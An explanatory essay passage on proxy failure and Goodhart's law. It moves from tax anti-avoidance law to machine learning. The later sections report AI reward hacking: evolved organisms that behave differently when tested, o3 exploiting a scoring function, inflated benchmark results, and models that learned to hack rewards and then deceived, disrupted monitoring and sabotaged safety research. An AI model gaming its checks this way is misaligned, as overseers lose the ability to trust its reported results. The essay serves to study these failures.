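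Formal rules can also help with checking laws for inconsistencies. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could find a known inconsistency in the US tax code. GPT-4o succeeded with only one of three ways of phrasing the request, and struggled without expert guidance. The paper recommends using language models to translate the legal text into formal rules and a logic program to check them. Such a program will give the same answer every time, but that answer can be wrong if the language model mistranslates the text.

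A model may also exploit a loophole without being told to look for one. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models ambiguous rules in games and tax problems, where one reading benefited the model or the person it represented. Stronger models sometimes chose that reading, but even the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far from consistent. The tax results are hard to interpret because the models often inferred that the government wanted the person to pay less, so choosing the favourable reading may have been an attempt to follow the rule's purpose.

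Advisers can use the same tools as tax authorities, and a high failure rate matters less to them because one workable scheme may earn enough to make up for many useless ones. Blair-Stanek and colleagues therefore published only five of their 36 strategies. They shared the full set with researchers at the IRS and offer it to others who agree to use it against tax abuse.

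## Can law enforce its purpose against its wording?

Legislators who redraft a rule usually close one loophole at a time. Courts and legislatures have also tried a broader remedy, the anti-avoidance rule, which denies people the benefit of any loophole they exploit. Most of these rules concern tax. The American version began with a taxpayer who wanted to sell some shares in 1928.

### A company that lasted six days

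Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. The shares had risen in value. As the Second Circuit (1934), a federal appeals court, explained, United would have owed tax if it had sold them, and Gregory would have owed a further tax on the dividend when it passed her the profit. She took another route:

1. On 18 September she set up a new company, Averill.
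2. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to Gregory.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares, its only assets.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, which bore less tax than a dividend.

The law let shareholders receive shares tax-free in a "reorganization". It defined a reorganization as a transfer of all or part of a company's assets to a second company that the first company or its shareholders controlled immediately afterwards. United had transferred part of its assets to Averill, and Gregory, United's only shareholder, controlled Averill. The Board of Tax Appeals therefore ruled for Gregory, but the Second Circuit reversed the decision.

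In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court also ruled against her. It accepted that people may reduce or avoid tax by legal means, and said that her motive would not have mattered if a reorganisation had really taken place. But the statute required the transfer to be made "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization", which the Court took to mean the reorganisation of a business. Averill had no business and existed only to pass the shares to Gregory. The Court said that accepting the scheme would "exalt artifice above reality".

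The statute used control of the second company as a proxy for a genuine restructuring, but the Court asked whether a genuine restructuring had taken place. American judges still disagree about whether the Court only interpreted the word "reorganization" or allowed judges to override any tax provision that someone exploits.

### Ramsay and its limits

British courts were more literal at the time. The Duke of Westminster had replaced part of his gardener's wages with annual payments under a deed, and sought to deduct those payments from his taxable income. In a case reported in 1936, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, allowed the deduction.

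The turning point was the House of Lords' decision in *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981). Ramsay, a farming company, had made a taxable gain of £187,977 by selling its farm. It wanted a loss to set against the gain, so it bought what Lord Wilberforce called a "ready-made scheme" from a specialist firm. ACCA, an accountants' body, explains that the scheme moved value out of some shares and into a loan. If £100 moves, the company makes a £100 loss on the shares and a £100 gain on the loan, so it is no richer or poorer. Ramsay claimed the loss on the shares and argued that the gain on the loan was exempt from tax.

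The Lords held that the gain on the loan was taxable, which was enough to defeat the scheme. They also held that a court need not consider each step of a planned scheme in isolation. As a whole, this scheme produced neither a gain nor a loss.

ACCA's *Furniss v Dawson* describes how the Lords extended the principle. The owners of two family companies had agreed to sell their shares to an outside buyer. To take advantage of the tax rules, they first exchanged their shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, which then made the sale. The Lords treated the two steps as one direct sale. In *Craven v White* (1988), however, they refused to do the same where the owners had made the exchange before they were sure of a buyer.

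The House of Lords set another limit in *MacNiven v Westmoreland Investments Ltd* (2001). A company had borrowed from its lender to pay the interest it owed that lender. The Lords held that it had still "paid" the interest, because it had discharged a legal debt. Since a 2004 case involving Barclays, British courts have generally treated Ramsay as ordinary interpretation. They ask what the provision is meant to cover and whether the transaction, viewed realistically, falls within it.

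In a 2025 dispute over a tax treaty, the judges of the UK Supreme Court disagreed about when and how the Ramsay principle applies and left the law unclear, according to Mondaq's *RBC from the island of literal interpretation to the continental shelf*.

### Three statutory tests

Legislatures have written similar tests into statute. In section 7701(o) of the tax code, added in 2010, the US Congress codified the "economic substance doctrine" that courts had developed since *Gregory*. Britain enacted its general anti-abuse rule in 2013. Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive required member states to apply such a rule to corporate tax from 2019.

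| Rule | When it applies | What makes an arrangement fail |
|---|---|---|
| US section 7701(o) | The doctrine is "relevant" to the transaction | Apart from federal income tax, the taxpayer's economic position does not change meaningfully, or the taxpayer has no substantial purpose |
| UK general anti-abuse rule | A tax advantage is a main purpose | Nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action, given the law's principles and policy |
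| EU Article 6 | A tax advantage is a main purpose | It defeats the object or purpose of the tax law and lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality |

The British test is the hardest for a tax authority to meet. Officials must show that no reasonable person could defend the arrangement, and they must first ask an independent panel for its opinion. An arrangement that changes nothing economically could therefore fail the American test but pass the British one if respectable advisers regard it as normal tax planning.

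The American rule also carries a penalty. Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026), in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, put it at 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. Good faith is generally no defence. Suppose a scheme saves an amount of tax T, and the authorities have a probability p of finding and defeating it. Ignoring fees and interest, the expected gain from an undisclosed scheme is

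(1 − p) × T − p × 0.4T = T × (1 − 1.4p)

This is positive unless p exceeds about 71 per cent. Without a penalty, it would be positive whenever the scheme had any chance of surviving, because a taxpayer who lost would pay only the tax they already owed.

### Why tax law might need a standard

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive safely. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared their costs. A rule is expensive to write because lawmakers have to work out its content in advance, but people can then follow it and courts can apply it cheaply. A standard costs less to write but more to use, because each driver, adviser and judge has to work out what it requires.

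Whether a precise rule is better than a standard depends on how often the situation arises. Suppose it costs $1 million to write a precise rule for some type of transaction, and the rule saves $1,000 each time it replaces a standard. The rule pays for itself after 1,000 transactions. If only five people a year make such transactions, lawmakers should leave them to a standard, or accept that a simpler rule will treat them wrongly.

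David Weisbach, another legal scholar, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that tax law cannot safely ignore rare transactions in this way. If a simple rule taxes a rare transaction too lightly, advisers will find the transaction and sell it to clients until it becomes common. To prevent this with rules alone, lawmakers would have to cover a huge number of transactions that nobody has thought of yet. A standard can deal with them as they arise, so the rules can remain simpler.

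This is proxy failure by selection. A rule that works for 999 transactions in 1,000 looks accurate until advisers search for the remaining one, just as the buyer who kept only the highest-scoring items ended up with only faulty ones. Companies ordinarily last longer than six days, with few exceptions, but if Gregory had won, anyone whose company held valuable shares would have had a reason to create a six-day company.

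Weisbach's argument is strongest for transactions that are easy to copy. It does not show that a standard should replace the rules for wages or ordinary share sales, which are common and leave much less room for inventing ways around the rules.

### Project Soy

In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide how far the American standard reaches. The case concerned a plan that the telecommunications company Liberty Global had code-named Project Soy. An affiliate would sell its stake in a Belgian business, Telenet, to Liberty Global's British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. American law treated such a gain as a deductible dividend, up to the amount of Telenet's accumulated earnings.

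The American owner would normally have owed tax on those earnings. But because of a mismatch in a 2017 tax law, it owed this tax only if it still held the company on the last day of the company's tax year. Over four days in December 2018, Liberty Global rearranged Telenet's internal structure to create about $4.8 billion of earnings on paper, then completed the sale before the year ended. It later sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

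The US Treasury had tried to close the gap in 2019 with a precise regulation that it backdated to the start of 2018. The trial court struck it down because the Treasury had not first given the public notice and a chance to comment. The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine.

Liberty Global conceded that the first three of its four steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. But it argued that the doctrine was not "relevant" because the company had complied with the code and used ordinary business steps. Two of the three judges disagreed, saying the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. They added that if ordinary steps were immune, advisers would soon "inoculate" complex schemes by including a few of them.

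The third judge, Allison Eid, dissented. She would apply the doctrine only where a provision itself depends on economic reality, such as one that refers to a "loss" or a "debt". Congress often allows people to choose a legal form purely for its tax consequences, as when they classify a business. Eid argued that the majority had given the government a "blank check" to attack transactions it disliked.

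In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting. Eid pointed out that the Tax Court had decided in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025) that relevance is a separate question from the two-part test. Treating it separately did not help the taxpayer in *Patel*, however. The Tax Court still found that payments to supposed insurance companies lacked economic substance, and upheld the 40 per cent penalty.

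### The case against judging by purpose

The most practical objection to enforcing a law's purpose against its wording is uncertainty. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that detailed rules let taxpayers and the government calculate tax with reasonable accuracy and predictability. A company that cannot predict how a court will treat a transaction may abandon it even if it is legitimate, especially if a good-faith mistake still brings a penalty. The law firm Davis Polk complains that the Liberty Global decision gives no meaningful guidance.

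Critics also object to official discretion. In *Gregory*, the Board of Tax Appeals had reasoned that Congress did not leave officials to decide when to recognise or ignore a company. Discretion can change a law's effect without changing its text. According to Preng and colleagues, the IRS used section 7701(o) sparingly until 2022, when it decided to apply the section much more aggressively.

Purpose tests can also treat similar people differently. In 1979 the House of Lords upheld a scheme in which a taxpayer sold a series of annual payments for a lump sum and deducted the payments from his income. In 1993 it applied Ramsay to essentially the same scheme and refused to follow its earlier decision. A precise rule can also treat similar people differently. Under the window tax, a Ludlow householder with nine windows could be treated differently from a neighbour with ten, but both would have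 known which side of the line they were on.

The objection in principle to enforcing a tax law's purpose against its wording is that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as the law allows. The Second Circuit accepted this even as it ruled against Gregory, adding that nobody has even a patriotic duty to increase their taxes. But the principle doesn't settle whether what the law allows depends on its words alone or on its words read in light of their purpose. A stronger form of the objection is that people should have fair warning of what the law forbids. That argument is strongest for someone who could not have known that an arrangement was suspect. It is weaker for Liberty Global, whose executives knew before they completed their plan that the Treasury intended to close the gap.

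### Do these rules reduce avoidance?

The best evidence comes from comparisons across countries. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, studied what happened when countries enacted or strengthened such rules. For each reform, they compared the change in avoidance among firms in the reforming country with the change among firms elsewhere over the same period. They made each comparison separately before pooling the results, so that countries that had already reformed would not distort them.

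Avoidance fell significantly after the reforms, especially among firms that had avoided the most tax beforehand and in countries where the taxpayer has to prove their case. Chance explains part of the larger fall among the heaviest avoiders, because firms with unusually low tax bills tend to move back towards the average. Their larger fall supports the rules only if similar firms in other countries moved back less.

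In a 2020 draft of the study, Cowx and Kerr measured avoidance by the effective tax rate, which is a firm's tax as a share of its profit. This is another proxy, because a firm that pays $15 million on a profit of $100 million in a country with a 25 per cent tax rate may be exploiting loopholes or claiming a credit that the government wants it to use. In the draft, they also found that corporate tax revenue rose as a share of national income, which makes it less likely that the change was only in how firms reported their profits.

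Evidence from China is weaker. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 firms from 2006 to 2010 and found that avoidance fell after a general rule took effect in January 2008. But China overhauled its corporate tax law on the same day and cut the main rate from 33 to 25 per cent. A lower rate makes avoidance less valuable, so the fall may not be due to the anti-avoidance rule.

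An OECD study found that strong anti-avoidance rules can reduce profit shifting, in which multinational companies move profits to low-tax countries. But its index, described in *Anti-avoidance rules against international tax planning*, combines general rules with four other kinds of measure, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the general rules.

A general anti-avoidance rule also needs courts and officials who can use it. Poland enacted one in 2003, but its constitutional court struck it down in May 2004. More specific rules may not work either. *Intended and unintended consequences of anti-avoidance rules* used every corporate tax return in Uganda to study a 2018 rule against shifting profits through debt. The rule did not significantly increase the profits that multinationals reported there.

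A general anti-avoidance rule may not be worth having even if it does reduce avoidance, because firms may give up useful transactions along with abusive ones. *Anti-Tax Avoidance Rules and the Real Effects on Foreign Direct Investment* points out that multinationals can also respond by moving real investment to other countries.

### Advisers study the new test

A judge cannot observe what Congress intended or what a company really wanted, and has to infer both from documents, the sequence of steps in the transaction and the effect on the company's finances. These are proxies too, and advisers have begun to optimise them. Preng and colleagues recommend that taxpayers record a genuine non-tax purpose at the time of the transaction and disclose enough to avoid the higher penalty "without having to disclose too much". Although a company with a real purpose should keep such records anyway, one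 without it can produce similar paperwork.

Congress anticipated one form of gaming in section 7701(o). A taxpayer can rely on potential profit to show economic substance only if the expected profit before tax is substantial relative to the tax benefit. A scheme that saves $28 million in tax cannot pass by earning $10,000 from a bond. Advisers then have a reason to combine the scheme with a profitable investment that their client would have made anyway, so the outcome depends heavily on what counts as one transaction. The Tenth Circuit looked at Project Soy as a whole when it decided that the economic substance doctrine was relevant, but it disregarded only the three steps that lacked substance, which the real sale could not save.

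When a court judges by purpose, the judge's test therefore becomes the new proxy. This test is usually harder to game, because the judge applies it after seeing the scheme and can discount evidence created just to pass it. Passing may also require a real change in behaviour. If Averill had run a business for several years, Gregory would have had a much stronger claim that the transaction was a reorganisation, but she would also have had to wait for her money and risk losing some of it.

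## What do machines do when they are given a score?

A judge who sees a company that lasted six days can ask what the law was for, but a program that breeds or trains other programs works only from the score it applies. This makes machine learning a good place to test Goodhart's law, as does the fact that researchers have to define the proxy exactly and can raise the optimisation pressure in known steps. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out that training a neural network means adjusting it to improve a chosen number, so the measure is the target by definition.

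Researchers often can't measure the goal separately from the score. Thomas and Uminsky describe a model that used medical records to predict who would later have a stroke. Some of the best predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause. The records showed only who had seen a doctor and received a diagnosis, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care.

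### Selection without understanding

In digital evolution, a computer copies the programs or simulated creatures that score best, makes random changes to the copies, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of the results.

The researcher Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that could jump. He scored each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high they lifted whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures, each a long pole with a heavy head, improved their scores on the new measure almost tenfold. They kicked off, toppled head first and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

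Another group used selection to repair a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. A version that always returned an empty list passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently when tested. He was studying how they cope with harmful mutations, so he wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. His system tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared. When Ofria varied the inputs, some organisms performed the tasks that sped up their replication only part of the time, so some of them still passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each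 line of descent.

Volkswagen's software also detected a test and changed the car's behaviour, but people had written it to do so. Ofria's organisms had no concept of a test, and nobody designed their trick. It evolved because selection kept whichever organisms passed.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 that researchers submitted, so the collection cannot show how often selection goes wrong like this. They think a gap between the intended and the actual score is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises people. In most of their cases, researchers eventually closed the gap, though Krcah's and Ofria's first attempts failed.

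### Measuring the rise and fall

Such stories don't show how the damage grows with optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, designed an experiment to measure that growth. Reward models, which score a language model's answers, normally learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Checking the results against new human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the goal.

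The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed. They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that its answers score higher.

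With either method, the gold score at first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the gain in the gold score over the starting model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one, so it measures how far optimisation has changed the model's behaviour. The coefficient α reflects how much the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how quickly that gain shrinks. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy.

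For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives d = 2.43, and choosing from 60,000 gives only 3.16. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values):

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which here corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and even choosing the best of 60,000 is far better than no selection.

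Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies lowered β and that more training data reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started from a better position, but it did not exploit the proxy more, though they compared only two sizes of model.

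"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. This is an interpretation of the curve, since the experiment did not isolate the mechanism. The gold scorer is also a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what people prefer when they compare two answers and what they want.

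### What later experiments changed

Some newer training methods adjust a language model directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with three such methods. When they allowed the model to change a lot, it performed best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning formula and the best-of-n formula, a simple quadratic in d, both fitted their results, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for any particular equation. They measured the goal by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries, which is again a proxy.

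Smaller models deteriorated sooner in these experiments, just as Gao and colleagues had found that smaller proxies failed sooner. This need not conflict with the earlier finding about model size, because here the same model is both the optimiser and the proxy.

They had not found a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the true values of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their theorem limits the average gain to

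gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best. If p is 1 per cent, a five-hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling from 2.3σ to 4.2σ, which is slightly less than double.

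Aouad and colleagues then repeated Gao's design with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters. The highest gold score each proxy could achieve grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxies, growth with ln M itself fitted almost as well, but growth with M or √M clearly did not. The theorem only sets a ceiling, so it doesn't explain why the gold score falls after its peak.

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the goal improve and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount, which does no harm because the answers are still ranked correctly. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the goal may improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions.

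Recent training runs show at least two of these shapes. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions from a reward based on a marking scheme. Its gold score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy rose to 72 per cent. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, reports a decline that began much sooner. Accuracy fell from 50 per cent at step 15 of 476 to 44 per cent at step 30 and 33 per cent at step 45. By the end, the model's answers were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon. Of 320 test questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only four right that it had previously got wrong.

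### Models that know what the user wants

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well without doing the intended task. Krcah's creatures had no way to represent his goal, which was for them to jump. Current language models can usually describe what a user wants, so a lack of information about the goal no longer explains all reward hacking.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported many cases of models gaming their scores in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program for a calculation, but it wrote one that returned the answer the scoring program had already worked out. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered no every time.

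METR detected reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could see the whole scoring function. Those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so visibility may not be the only reason for the difference. METR's detection methods missed some cases, so the true rates may be considerably higher.

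Changing the instructions made little difference on the task where METR tried it. With the original wording, o3 planned to exploit the scoring in 80 per cent of 20 runs. The rate was still 80 per cent when METR asked it not to cheat, and was 95 per cent when METR asked it to use only methods the designer intended. With so few runs, that increase could be chance, but the requests clearly did not solve the problem. METR knew of only one person who had done anything similar on its tasks, although people could earn money for a high score. But people also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

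METR also notes that its tests give the model no reward. The optimisation happened during training, and the behaviour carried over to tests that resemble training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a later experiment with o3 that is consistent with this. As training progressed, o3 increasingly did what the grader would reward when that conflicted with the user's instructions. Rogero wrote the overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, but it draws mostly on other organisations' findings.

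Training can also spread a quirk that nobody exploits on purpose. According to Rogero, OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained new models on those answers. As in evolution, each round started with an error that earlier rounds had already spread.

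Pursuing a score can also lead models to do harm outside the task being scored. In a November 2025 Anthropic study summarised by Rogero, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. This resembles Campbell's law more than Goodhart's, because optimising for the score damaged behaviour that the score did not measure. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked outside computer systems during an evaluation, which Rogero attributes to an apparent attempt to cheat.

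It is unclear whether more capable models reward hack more often. In two of the comparisons that Rogero cites, they generally did, though each had one developer's models as an exception. In another, they did so less often. The developers, tasks and definitions of cheating differ between these studies.

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software, so the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

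| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting a cheat as a failure may understate Sol's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits Sol with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

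### When a benchmark wears out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a model's score on it is a proxy for the model's ability on similar work. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, models try to fix real faults in public software, and each project's own tests are used to check the results. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, recount that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026, after an audit found two problems.

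One was that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, probably because the problems and the software were public and had entered their training data. A model that has memorised a solution can pass without being able to solve a new problem of the same difficulty. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the web.

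The other problem was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent. Some tests rejected working solutions, which lowers a model's score, whereas exposure inflates it. The flaws were there from the start, so optimisation did not cause them.

But optimisation makes the flaws matter more. The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If models could pass those only by remembering the expected answers, a model that hadn't memorised them could score at most 83.6 per cent, and the best systems were already near 80. In practice the limit is less strict, because a correct solution will sometimes happen to pass a flawed problem. Still, as models solve more of the sound problems, further gains depend increasingly on the flawed ones, where remembering the expected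 answer helps more than skill. A benchmark can therefore separate weak models from good ones but be of little use for ranking the best.

A successor, SWE-bench Pro, was meant to limit models' prior exposure to the problems, partly by using code that is not public. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it appeared, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older benchmark. As Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, the new problems were also longer and harder, so the gap is not due to exposure alone.

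Models can also find answers during the test, even if those answers weren't in their training data. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. It may have misclassified some attempts, and Claude might have solved some of those problems without looking up the solution.

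Public rankings can mislead even when every answer is honest. According to research cited by Landgrebe and Smith, some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. The published score then partly reflects luck, as the score of an employer's top applicant does.

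## Is it one principle or a family resemblance?

John and colleagues argue that one principle covers cases as physically different as a woman's body screening embryos, a school district testing pupils and a program training a language model. The principle is that when something pursues a goal through an imperfect proxy in a complex system, a pressure arises that makes the proxy diverge from the goal. The alternative is that the cases share only a family resemblance, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for things, such as games, that overlap in various ways but have no single feature in common.

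### Why proxies are hard to avoid

Besides the goal and the proxy, John and colleagues' theory has a regulator and agents. The regulator pursues the goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to the proxy. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator and the residents were the agents. In peafowl, peahens are the regulator and peacocks are the agents. A regulator doesn't need intentions, so a market can be one, and agents can be entirely passive.

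John and colleagues give three reasons why regulators nearly always depend on proxies:

- Limited observation: officials in Hanoi could not keep a running count of live rats. Even a perfect count would not have told them whom to pay, and each resident could have left the hunting to others.
- Limited prediction: a perfect proxy would have to reflect every consequence of everything the agents might do.
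- The need to choose: a regulator that ranks its options consistently acts as if it had given each option a score.

The third reason is weaker than the others. Consistent ranking requires a single scale, but that scale could be the goal itself if the regulator could observe it. In some activities the scale and the goal are the same, as in chess, where checkmate is by definition a win.

### A pressure, not a certain failure

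According to John and colleagues, the pressure arises under two conditions. Feedback based on the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be many causal routes to the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Their diagram separates actions or traits that promote only the goal, only the proxy, or both. A regulator rewards the proxy to encourage those that promote both, but agents tend to shift towards those that promote only the proxy, possibly at the expense of those that promote only the goal. The diagram would need an extra arrow to cover Hanoi, where breeding rats for their tails directly harmed the goal.

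Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week. An hour of class discussion adds 1 unit to the pupils' education and nothing to their test scores. An hour spent explaining tested material adds 1 to both. An hour of exam tricks adds only to the scores. The teacher spends four hours on discussion, four on explanation and two on paperwork until a reward leads them to maximise scores.

| Situation | What the teacher does | Education | Test score |
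|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | A mixture | 8 | 4 |
| With the reward, if an hour of tricks adds 0.5 to scores | Explains for ten hours | 10 | 10 |
| With the reward, if an hour of tricks adds 2 to scores | Teaches tricks for ten hours | 0 | 20 |

The same diagram describes both outcomes. The teacher gives up discussion in both, but education improves in one and collapses in the other. To predict which will happen, we need to know how much effort each route takes the agent, which the diagram doesn't show. John and colleagues observe that actions which raise only the proxy often seem easier. They also expect that the more complex a system is, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to serve the goal, though they acknowledge that this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

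### When something regulates the regulator

A regulator can also be an agent of something above it. In an example from John and colleagues, the market judges a firm by its profit, management judges the sales department by its revenue, and the department judges salespeople by how many calls they make. Salespeople may cut calls short to fit in more, and so lose sales. Revenue then falls, which gives the department's managers a reason to change the measure. If the department inflates its revenue with an accounting trick, profit suffers and management has a reason to step in. A firm that lets such problems grow may go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this a "proxy cascade", in which selection at the top limits failure at every level below.

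They contrast it with a Soviet story they describe as apocryphal. A factory rewarded for the number of nails it made produced millions of flimsy, useless ones. When planners rewarded weight instead, it made a single huge nail. In a market, customers could have refused to buy either.

But the cascade protects only what the top level selects for. A firm that saves money by polluting a river may increase its profit while harming people downstream. John and colleagues accept this and treat such social costs as a proxy failure of the market itself. In a commentary published with their article, Jakob Kapeller and colleagues add that profit can even be a poor guide to a firm's own performance. Scientific publishers have profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent, partly because researchers write and review articles for them without payment.

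Selection on regulators can also be weak. The psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols argues that institutions such as churches can last for centuries on the illusion that they have achieved their aims. Jonathan Bartlett points out that selection can eliminate a bad proxy but cannot create a better one, so somebody in the firm still has to think of one.

John and colleagues expect proxy failure to be more persistent where regulators face few constraints, as in some public institutions. The English emergency target does not fit this prediction neatly, since it seems to have saved lives even though no competitor could bankrupt the Department of Health. Voters arguably constrained the ministers, but almost any public body is accountable to someone, so the prediction is only useful if researchers decide beforehand what counts as a constraint.

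### Conflict, skill and speed

The psychologist Bruce Burns compares proxies with mental shortcuts. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and doctors can choose a treatment for heart attack patients by asking at most three yes-or-no questions. Such shortcuts lead to mistakes, but they do not seem to get worse with use. Burns thinks this is because the goals do not conflict. Doctors and hospitals both want patients to live, whereas the officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats and the residents wanted an income. He suggests that aligning the agents' goals with the regulator's may work better than looking for a better proxy.

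Conflicts of interest explain much of the gaming in institutions, but proxies can also fail without them. The evolved program that passed a sorting test by returning an empty list had no interests. A lucky test score can overstate an applicant's ability even when the applicant and the employer want the same thing.

Mihnea Moldoveanu, who studies management, emphasises the difference in skill between agent and regulator. In his example, a salesperson earns 10 per cent commission on the first $1 million of quarterly sales, 15 per cent on the second million and 20 per cent on anything more. Someone who sells $4 million evenly over the year earns $400,000, but they can earn $650,000 by closing every sale in one quarter. The firm can correct the scheme, but it hired the salesperson for knowledge that its managers lack, so the salesperson may well find another way to exploit it.

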